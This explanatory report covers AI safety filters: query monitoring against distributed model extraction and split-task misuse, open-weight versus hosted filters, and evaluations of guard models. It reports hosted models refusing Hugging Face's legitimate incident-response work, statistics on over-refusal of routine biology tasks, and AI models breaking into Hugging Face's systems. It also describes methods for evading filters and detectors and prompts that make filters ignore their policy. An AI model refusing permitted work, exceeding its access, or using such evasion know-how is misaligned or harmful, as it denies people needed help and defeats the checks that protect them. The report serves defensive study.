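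A provider could respond by setting a stricter limit, but honest queries can also resemble one another, as when a security camera produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks for a pattern in the scores. An attacker chooses each query after seeing the answer to the last one, so the scores depend on one another, unlike those of harmless camera pictures. The provider can run this check even if it never shows the scores to customers.

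With both checks, the system found every attack series in the tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. Other leading detectors found 97% and wrongly flagged 42%. Even a 6% rate would be a heavy burden if only one series in 1,000 came from an attacker, because the system would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack. The tests used images, so the figures may not hold for files or messages.

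### Attacks spread over many accounts

A detector that looks at one account at a time misses an attacker who divides the work among many. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a provider could find such a group of accounts from their queries alone, without payment or network data. The experiment mixed real chat logs with queries from 50 simulated accounts that were trying to copy the model, each sending about as many queries as a typical user.

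The final test used 17 weeks of logs that were not used to design the system. The system caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Detectors that examined accounts separately caught almost none in the earlier weeks. When the attackers hid their queries among ordinary ones, the best version still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

These attackers were unusually easy to find because they made up 14% to 50% of the observed accounts. When 2.5% or less of the accounts were attackers, Khilar found no detector that both caught them and kept false alarms low. At a large provider with 100,000 active accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05% of the total.

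The main obstacle is that honest users also behave alike. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar shows that if an honest group behaves exactly like the attackers in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, then the chance of catching the attackers in a given week is at most

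*α* / *π*

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the provider can catch the attackers in at most 5% of weeks. When Khilar simulated honest users running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, one of the detectors raised an alarm about 80% of the time. A customer who tests a hosted filter before buying it could look like an attacker for the same reason.

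Attackers who stay hidden also gain less. In Khilar's experiment, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. Khilar also calculated that, with 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, an attacker could safely add about 51 useful queries to what ordinary users would send anyway, if the provider already knew which accounts to watch. An attacker could add more if the provider didn't know, but AISI's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

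Query monitoring works better combined with other evidence. When Khilar's system started with 30% of the attacking accounts, which a provider might identify from shared payment details, it found 96% to 100% of them. That result is optimistic, since the system was given the number of accounts to find and Khilar set its alarm threshold using the test data. But Anthropic also relied on several kinds of evidence, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and network addresses.

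All of this concerns copying a model. A search for inputs that evade the model may be easier to spot than copying, because it keeps submitting versions of the same harmful file or message.

### Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests

People can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites fraudsters who used a chatbot to apply for jobs under false identities, asking separately for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

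Their benchmark uses difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse to answer. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks when it judged each prompt separately, but only 0.60 on the prompts from split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split tasks.

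The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard 3 and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can push incriminating prompts out of a short history by sending many harmless ones. Harmless prompts still raised the false-alarm rate considerably for every detector in the study. The method also requires the provider to identify which prompts come from the same person, so it depends on the account checks described above.

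These attackers wanted answers from a general-purpose model. Someone rehearsing against a filter has fewer ways to avoid detection, because they eventually have to submit the harmful input to find out whether it passes.

### Repairing a hosted model

AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack before publishing, and both companies added protections against it. Their customers didn't have to install anything.

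Anthropic has also replaced its entire filter. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses a fortieth of the computing power of the study's baseline filter and refuses 0.05% of real requests. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight test questions. All of these results are Anthropic's own.

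Attackers can still use some of what they have learned after a model is replaced. Judging by the Gmail study, if an update changes a filter about as much as a fresh round of training, roughly a third of the old evading inputs might still work. Training on known attacks should lower that share, while small adjustments to the existing weights would probably leave it higher.

Repairs also don't stop the attacker from searching again. AISI warns that better filters may not be enough to stop its method, and recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many queries. Attackers can react quickly to a new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

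### Old copies of published weights

When the publisher of an open-weight filter releases a better version, it can't recall the old one, which stays in use until each operator replaces it. There was a similar delay in updating installed copies of Cylance after BlackBerry had repaired its cloud scoring.

There seems to be no published measurement of how long organisations keep running old versions of open-weight filters. The nearest evidence is Arbaugh and colleagues' finding that ordinary software is patched slowly. Filters could be updated faster or slower than that. Replacing a file of weights is often simple, but an operator who has retrained the filter or chosen a special threshold has to repeat that work for the new version.

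Attackers can also download the new version, check which of the inputs that evaded the old version still pass, and look for inputs that pass both. Suppose 700 of 1,000 organisations have updated. An input that passes only the old version works against the other 300, and one that passes both works against all 1,000.

Hosting speeds up a repair only after the provider notices the fault, and an attacker who sparingly uses an input that evades the model may leave few signs.

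### A product that changed during testing

Some commercial products change without a new version. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used an automated attacker made by their employer, Horizon3.ai, to repeatedly attack a test network of eight machines. The network was protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a security product that runs partly on customers' machines and partly in Microsoft's cloud. On 18 May, the product's automatic response component recorded 111 blocking events. Two days later, with the same settings, it recorded 991, including new types of blocking.

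The researchers name accumulated activity as one factor, but they didn't isolate the cause. When they began clearing old alerts between tests, the number fell to 2 in one set of trials and 71 in another. They had also switched off the cloud-based protection because Microsoft changes it independently, so an ordinary customer might see even more variation.

A criminal who rehearses on a rented copy could therefore get a result that doesn't hold at the target. The difference can also help the criminal, because if repeated tests make the rented copy stricter, an attack that gets past it may work even better on a target with no recent alerts.

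The changes also make honest evaluation harder. Prinos and Brush compared two AI agents that choose settings for Defender. In one set of trials, the number of blocks fell by almost 700 with both agents. In another, it rose by 276 with one agent and fell by 25 with the other. They attribute these swings to the product rather than the agents' choices. In five of the eight trials, Defender's automatic component made at least 98% of the recorded blocks, and customers can't see how it reaches its decisions.

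A provider's quick repair may also have to wait for the customer to enforce it. Microsoft recommends running new blocking rules for 30 days in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, so that customers can find false alarms before enforcing them.

### The costs of depending on a provider

A defender who uses a hosted model needs the provider's continued permission. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Singh, OpenAI said that not every organisation would qualify for verification. Members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme who don't get the required security key return to the standard level of access. Hosted models can also refuse a task, as they did in July 2026 when Hugging Face's response team asked them to analyse its attack logs.

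Using a hosted model also means sending private data outside the organisation, such as email attachments to a mail filter or unpublished source code to a code reviewer. Better monitoring can mean keeping more of this data for longer. Khilar's system compares each week with the four before it and sets its alarm threshold from the previous eight weeks, so it needs about twelve weeks of history. It can work from numerical summaries of the queries, which reveal less than the full text. Brown and colleagues' method needs the suspicious prompts themselves, some of which come from innocent users.

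Unannounced changes can disrupt a customer's own settings. A bank might choose a threshold at which the filter blocks 2% of honest messages, and an update might then shift the scores so that the filter blocks 4% at the same threshold. The bank would have to keep testing the filter to notice, and the provider could mistake those regular tests for an attack.

All customers of a hosted filter share its faults until the provider repairs them. Switching vendors may not spread the risk much, because six companies hold 57.7% of the business market for endpoint protection, according to figures that Prinos and Brush cite. A faulty update also reaches all customers at once, whereas operators who install their own updates can try them on a few machines first.

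## What open weights give defenders and outside testers

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 for organisations that want to run a filter themselves and set their own rules for it. It comes in two sizes, and its licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy it for free.

To build most filters, developers write a policy, collect thousands of texts labelled according to it, and train the model to reproduce the labels. The filter is not given the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so changing a rule means training it again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the customer submits the policy along with each text to check, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating, try it on some old posts, read the reasoning wherever the verdict was wrong, and reword the rule the same afternoon.

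This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow to check everything on a large platform. For its own products, OpenAI first runs small, fast filters and sends only the relevant content to an internal reasoning tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner on a test where a model had to give the right label under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this 46.3% of the time, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard 32.5%.

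ROOST presented the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chance for everyone to study "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products". OpenAI describes it more narrowly, as an open version of an approach it developed internally, and the different scores of the open and internal models suggest that they are not identical. The download therefore gives an attacker the exact weights used by any company that installed gpt-oss-safeguard, but only a stand-in for the model OpenAI uses in its own products.

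ROOST argued for openness on the grounds that closed systems concentrate risk and that organisations should be able to decide for themselves what counts as harmful. It also started a community where users of open safety models share test results. OpenAI called the release a preview and asked for feedback.

### The dispute over the release

Nolan reported three researchers' views on attackers. None of them denied that the release would help attackers, but they disagreed about how much that matters.

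Nolan's example of the bypasses that worried Krueger is a prompt that tricks the filter into ignoring the policy it should enforce. OpenAI's own tests give some reason to worry about this. In one, a user tried to make the model print a phrase that the operator's instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time, down from 78% for the model it came from, and the smaller one 51%, down from 64%. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores fell. However, it ran these tests with the models working as chatbots, which it advises against, so the results may not hold when they work as filters. The larger model also did better than the model it came from on a related test, in which users tried to extract its instructions.

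Mavroudis thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own models low because it has other safeguards, including security experts who keep looking for weaknesses. A small company that downloads the filter usually has no such team. Mavroudis's argument that sharing defences makes them stronger over time also requires someone to find and fix weaknesses. Trager's argument that open filters are worth having against less determined attackers doesn't require this.

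John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worried that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one company's idea of safety would become everyone's. Letting customers write their own policies partly addresses this, since two customers can give the same model opposite rules. But OpenAI's training still affects how the model interprets those rules.

### Ten public filters on new prompts

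Mavroudis's prediction depends partly on what outside testers find. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. All ten are free to download, so a single academic could run them on one data-centre chip.

The test had 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. Young suspects that some developers had trained their filters on the public collections, which would inflate their scores. The study can't prove this, because the new prompts may be harder or of a different kind.

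The new set also has a smaller share of harmless prompts, which exaggerates the drop in some filters' scores. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Working back from Young's totals gives a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each filter blocked.

| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts blocked (estimate) | Harmful new prompts blocked (estimate) |
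|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Its main problem is that it missed most attacks in both sets, including the well-known ones.

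Young also found faults that an accuracy score would not show. NVIDIA's Nemotron filter and the smaller Granite Guardian wrote the harmful content a prompt asked for, instead of classifying the prompt, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. An operator can guard against this by blocking any request for which the filter doesn't return a verdict. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending only on the template that wrapped the prompt, so an operator who uses the wrong template could lose about 20 points.

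The new prompts are a small sample, with a margin of error of about eight points, and all are single messages in English. At least one published example is a question that an honest employee might ask, although the people who labelled the prompts nearly always agreed. Young sent each prompt to each filter once and didn't revise the ones that failed. The results therefore show how well the filters work against someone who hasn't rehearsed, and an attacker who searched the weights would probably do better.

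### Six filters on biology tasks

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran a narrower test, reported in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It gave six open filters 73 tasks, of which 33 concealed a biological threat and 40 were routine research. Each filter judged each task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats, the highest share, but it also blocked 55% of the legitimate research. Nemotron blocked only 12% of the legitimate research but caught just 9% of the threats. gpt-oss-safeguard fell between them, catching eight of the 33 threats and blocking 11 of the 40 legitimate research tasks. It judged 37 of the 73 cases correctly, three fewer than a filter that let everything through would have.

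The French company Mistral had released one of the six, Shieldstral, only a few days earlier, without publishing results on this kind of task. Shieldstral returns a score, so LatchBio could test every threshold, and none worked well. The average score was 0.072 for legitimate tasks and 0.005 for threats, so the filter tended to rate legitimate tasks as more dangerous. Its AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

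Access to each filter's full output also helped LatchBio see why the verdicts were wrong. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but it cited that category 34 times for legitimate research and three times for real threats. It caught threats mostly under a category for misuse of computer code, probably because the tasks contained scripts and data files. In most runs, the reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard mentioned that the task could have both good and harmful uses, but the model still judged the task harmless in 84% of the runs on threats. In one example, it accepted the stated purpose without analysing the genetic data. Its reasoning was typically more than twice as long when it caught a threat.

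That finding suggests that a policy telling the model to examine the data before accepting the stated purpose might work better. LatchBio used one short policy for every task, so it's unclear how much a better one would help. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another open filter, also tests gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy its developers wrote themselves, because the model comes without one. Two testers can therefore get different results from the same weights, and neither result shows how well a customer's own policy will work.

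The tasks were also harder than a filter's usual work. LatchBio took them from a test for AI agents, which can use analysis software, while these filters had to read long genetic sequences as plain text. Llama Guard 4 was the only filter whose published categories explicitly mentioned biological weapons. Because the sample was small, eight catches out of 33 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 41%.

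### Whether anyone fixed the faults

Operators can act on tests like these immediately by avoiding a weak filter or changing how they use it. The filter itself improves only if someone acts on the results, and there's much less evidence that this happens. Young and LatchBio each measured the filters once, so their results can't show what the developers did afterwards. Young also left the detailed prompt templates out of the paper to prevent misuse, so developers can't train on them from the paper alone.

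Developers release new versions, as Meta did when it followed Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, but a new version isn't evidence that outside criticism led to it. The best-documented repair of an open defensive model is Gmail's replacement of Magika, which followed work by Google's own researchers.

Outsiders can also repair an open-weight filter themselves, which customers of a hosted filter cannot do. SingGuard-NSFA's developers, for example, improved Llama Guard 3, another company's filter. However, the improvement reaches only operators who hear about it and install the changed version.

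Mazin Gilbert, an executive director at the Agentic AI Foundation, acknowledges in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, but argues that this also makes it possible to fix them. It is harder to say how often flaws get fixed. A list of the faults outsiders have reported in open filters, with the date of each repair, would help settle the argument between Krueger and Mavroudis, but there doesn't seem to be one.

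### Testing hosted models from outside

Young left out hosted filters such as OpenAI's moderation service because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Outsiders generally need the provider's agreement to attack a hosted filter thoroughly. Providers can pay for reported flaws (bug bounties), hire testers, or work with government institutes.

AISI's automated attack led Anthropic and OpenAI to add protections, a clearer example of outside testing leading to a repair than either evaluation of open filters. But an academic working alone would find it much harder to arrange months of such testing than to download ten filters.

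Providers also decide much of what outsiders see. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for public institutions that could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. With such institutions, outside scrutiny would depend less on a company's invitation.

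Outside reports can also lead to harsher action than a repair. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. No government could do the same to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

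Outsiders can't see which part of a hosted model produced an answer, even when they are free to test it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. LatchBio, which helped create the test, explains that every refusal looks the same through an API, so testers couldn't tell whether it came from a filter on the request, a filter on the reply or some other safeguard. This was one reason LatchBio later tested open filters separately.

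Providers' own figures are also hard to check. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 leading models on biology prompts, notes that developers compete on how rarely their models refuse harmless requests, but that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. Results for hosted models can go out of date without warning, as Prinos and Brush found with Microsoft's product. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open filter can repeat an old test on the same weights years later.

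### The forensic work that hosted models refused

Open weights can also help defenders with work other than looking for faults. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what happened when the company's security team tried to use hosted models after the July intrusion.

The intruder had got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion partly because it uses language models to sort security alerts. The hosted models refused to help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

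Accounts differ on how much the hosted models refused. Hugging Face later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and that they refused "a large part" of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Swissinfo that the models had blocked all the requests. Refusals did not hinder the attacking models, because OpenAI had reduced them for a test of the models' hacking skills.

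The hosted models' safeguards, which probably included filters, raised a false alarm in this case. An organisation running its own filter could have changed the threshold for its incident team or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, rewritten the policy to permit log analysis. Customers of a hosted model have to ask the provider to make either change.

This benefit comes from access to a capable model and has little to do with scrutiny of it. Nobody at Hugging Face had to examine GLM 5.2's weights or find a flaw in it. A hosted model with fewer restrictions could have done the same analysis, though the attack logs would have left the company. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, was less cautious. He told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking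 anyone's permission".

### Verified access to hosted models

Since July, providers have tried to give defenders more access without publishing weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded a similar programme in October. The programme's Defense Access tier covers incident investigation and malware analysis, and its Red Team Access tier adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test.

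Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because these were all attacks, the results don't show whether Defense Access would have stopped Hugging Face from analysing its logs. Anthropic gives no figure for that kind of work.

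A company that applies for Defense Access after noticing a break-in might also not get an answer until the attack is over. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only from 9 to 13 July. The programme requires most members to let Anthropic retain data so that it can monitor for misuse.

OpenAI's figures show an even larger gap between tiers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of requests typical of defenders looking for flaws in code. Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders, complied with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for a more restricted tier, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar couldn't verify these numbers. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of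 the security company Illumio says Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face had. If so, Daybreak Blue must comply with a much larger share of an incident team's requests than of the ones OpenAI measured.

Some defenders won't get access to the models. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme in which 16 approved companies, including IBM and CrowdStrike, use the models on behalf of clients and give them the results. This could suit an organisation with no security staff, but the organisation would still depend on both OpenAI and the approved company in an emergency.

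In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Cory Ondrejka (2026) proposes giving verified defenders full access, logging everything they do, and speeding up approval during major incidents. His company sells planning software to the military and has a declared commercial interest in the question. He also wants someone to measure how long authorised defenders wait for the best available tool, which he says nobody does. He concedes that verification wouldn't remove the danger, because an intruder could steal a defender's login.

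SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that security teams test their hosted model on real malicious files before they need it, and keep a local model ready in case the hosted one refuses. Hugging Face already had machines that could run GLM 5.2. A school or small clinic may not, so its practical choice may be to arrange access to a hosted model before anything goes wrong.

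## Whether openness helps attackers and defenders equally

Krueger and Mavroudis disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a public filter. Security researchers once had much the same argument about software source code. In 2002, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, openness gives neither side an advantage. He counted any system whose flaws are easier to find as open, so his argument also covers published weights.

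### Why the two effects can cancel out

Anderson started from a theory of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Suppose a program has many bugs, random testing triggers bug *i* at a rate of *r*(*i*) per hour, and testers remove each bug as soon as they find it. After *T* hours, the chance that bug *i* remains is e^(−*r*(*i*)*T*). The program's failure rate *F* adds up each bug's rate multiplied by the chance that it remains:

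*F* = Σ *r*(*i*) × e^(−*r*(*i*)*T*) ≈ *K*/*T*

After 10,000 hours, testers have removed nearly all the bugs that show up quickly, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause failures, so most failures come from bugs that take around 10,000 hours to find. *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

Now suppose the developer hides the source code, so that every bug takes λ times longer to find. Each rate falls to *r*(*i*)/λ, and the sum becomes

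*F* ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*T*/λ) = *K*/*T*

The λ cancels because secrecy slows both sides. If λ = 5, *K* = 1 and testing lasts 10,000 hours, testing without the source code is equivalent to only 2,000 hours of open testing, so it leaves more bugs behind. An attacker with the code would then find a bug in about 2,000 hours. An attacker without it would need five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as if the program had been open from the start.

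In a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson lists its assumptions: bugs are numerous, independent and identically distributed, testers find them at random, and someone fixes them immediately.

The developer of a closed product can still read its code, which seems to break the symmetry between attackers and defenders. Anderson argues that this matters little because outside users soon do far more testing than the developer's staff. In his model, if insiders test for *A* hours with the code and outsiders for *B* hours without it, an outside attacker's success rate is *K*/(λ*A* + *B*). If the system is open, the rate is *K*/(*A* + *B*). With λ = 100, 10,000 inside hours and 10 million outside hours, opening the system raises the attacker's rate by only 10%. With λ = 5 and 10,000 hours on each side, it triples the rate.

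A hosted filter is probably closer to the second example. Its customers rarely send it harmful material, and when it misses some, they may never find out. So most of the useful testing comes from the provider and the few outsiders it invites.

The theorem also leaves out monitoring. λ represents a slower search, but a provider that monitors queries can end the search by closing the attacker's account. The theorem therefore fits the choice between open weights and a closed product that users install better than the choice between open weights and a hosted model.

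### What Anderson says breaks the tie

Anderson's theorem applies under ideal conditions, and he didn't claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. He compared it to a result in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and that result helps economists work out why.

Timing can make openness help attackers more than defenders. When someone publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly check whether it applies to open code, but has to build tests for a closed program. Defenders are often slow to fix bugs. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing updates that might break something.

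Openness may improve the quality of code and its testing. Programmers may write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their work, and users of open software may report problems more effectively. Anderson notes that Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the open GNU/Linux system, so under the theory Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He infers that better code or better testing helped GNU/Linux make up the difference.

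Hostile testers also find more flaws than paid ones. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

Vendors have reasons to keep quiet about flaws and delay repairs. Anderson's team once told a vendor about a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame. Opening a system would force such a vendor to act, but would also give it more bugs to fix at once.

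Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs with obscure cryptographic processors for about twenty years before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more attacks, and the technology became largely ineffective. A hosted filter that nobody outside the company has tested could fail in the same way.

Anderson thinks the most important asymmetry for security is that a large number of rare bugs favours attackers. If a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes around 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of removing the one that the attacker found. Defenders may also leave the testing to one another, and so do less of it than would be best for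 the group.

### Whether a learned filter has a list of bugs

The theorem assumes that each bug a tester finds is repaired, so that the number left falls by one, and that no old bug comes back. Ordinary software only roughly meets these conditions. Anderson cites a study by Eric Rescorla, which found that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities shrinks very slowly, if at all.

A learned filter is further from the ideal because its mistakes come from interactions among thousands or billions of parameters. Nasr and colleagues were able to alter every test file so that it fooled Magika, which left too many errors to fix one at a time. Training the model on altered files gave only limited protection.

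If repairs barely reduce the share of harmful inputs that get through, the failure rate stays near a constant *F*(0) however long the defenders test. Attackers with the weights succeed at that rate, and those without them succeed at *F*(0)/λ. Releasing the filter's weights therefore speeds up attackers by a factor of λ and gives defenders almost nothing, at least from finding evading inputs.

Anderson also expects most failures in mature software to come from newly added code. Retraining a filter to fix a flaw can change all of its weights, so even an old filter may behave like new code after each repair.

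Some faults in filters resemble ordinary bugs. Operators can lose 20 points of accuracy by choosing the wrong template for ShieldGemma, and the developer can prevent this by documenting the right one. Skylight found that Cylance's model relied too heavily on one type of feature, and correcting that affected a whole family of evading files. Anderson's argument fits these faults reasonably well, since outsiders with access can find them sooner and a single fix removes each one.

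Defenders can also use a model's weights to improve it without first finding a specific fault, as the developers of SingGuard-NSFA did with Llama Guard 3. The theorem leaves out this benefit, which a fair comparison would have to include.

### Hidden pits and repeated attacks

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor to the Clinton administration, asked in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) why computer experts distrust secrecy when armies depend on it. In his 2004 article, as summarised on the Cybersecurity Wiki page *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asks how much disclosing something would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, and the table adds examples from defensive models.

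| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Little | A lot | Gmail's method of scrambling files, without the key |
| Military | A lot | Little | Gmail's key |
| Information sharing | A lot | A lot | The weights of a widely used filter |
| Public domain | Little | Little | The fact that Gmail blocks files ending in .exe |

Information sharing is the difficult case because ideally only defenders would receive the information. According to the Wiki's summary, Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can make them adopt better defences. These conditions apply to the small organisations that download filters. Programmes that verify defenders before giving them access to hosted models are meant to reach defenders without telling everyone.

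To explain when secrecy works, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but one who escapes will walk around it next time and may tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack, and it protects less the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each try, and the more easily they can share what they learn.

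Software attackers usually have all these advantages. Swire considers a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker with one copy would be foolish to experiment, but an attacker with many copies can ruin eleven and get in on the twelfth. An attacker with an open filter is in an even better position, since failed tests don't damage the filter.

Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, a message to a security mailing list, defended his objection that anyone can run a program as many times as they need to attack it. Swire had answered that some programs run only on other people's systems, where an attacker may not have continuous access. Aitel replied that Swire was using "attack" for two different activities. A researcher looking for flaws in a program fully controls the copy and can always reset it. Breaking into someone else's computer comes later.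 This disagreement closely matches the difference between downloaded and hosted filters. Aitel accepted that web applications were one of the few exceptions, and a hosted filter, like a web application, runs on someone else's system.

Swire also suggested ways to make repeated attacks more like first ones. The owner of the house can fill in old pits and dig new ones at random. A software company could ship "five or fifty or five million separate versions" of a program, each slightly different, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next. He acknowledged that this could cause new bugs and burden honest users. For filters, this approach would require operators to run different models or settings instead of the same popular download.

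A provider can publish a filter and still have good reason to hide how it decides which accounts look suspicious. Senders usually notice when a filter blocks their message, but an attacker can be monitored many times without learning of it, as with a hidden camera. Banning an account does reveal something about how the provider identifies suspicious accounts.

### How much attackers learn

Adam Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the model but doubted that anyone could estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to prepare. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. Experience with hosted filters supports Shostack's warning. AISI's automated attack needed only a verdict of "blocked" or "allowed", which looks like very little information.

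Shostack also describes three markets for information about flaws: a public one, a restricted one for official sharing, and an underground one. It's hard to know how well the underground market works, so defenders can't easily tell whether disclosure would give attackers anything new. The sites that rent closed security products and scan malware in secret suggest that this market can be quite efficient.

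Information doesn't always spread quickly, though. The network security experts Swire interviewed said that many attackers followed scripts written by others. If a step failed, they might not understand why and would give up. Secrecy offers some protection against such attackers, even when it can't stop an expert. But attackers can reuse an input that evades thousands of identical filters without understanding why it works, so it may spread more easily than a long set of instructions.

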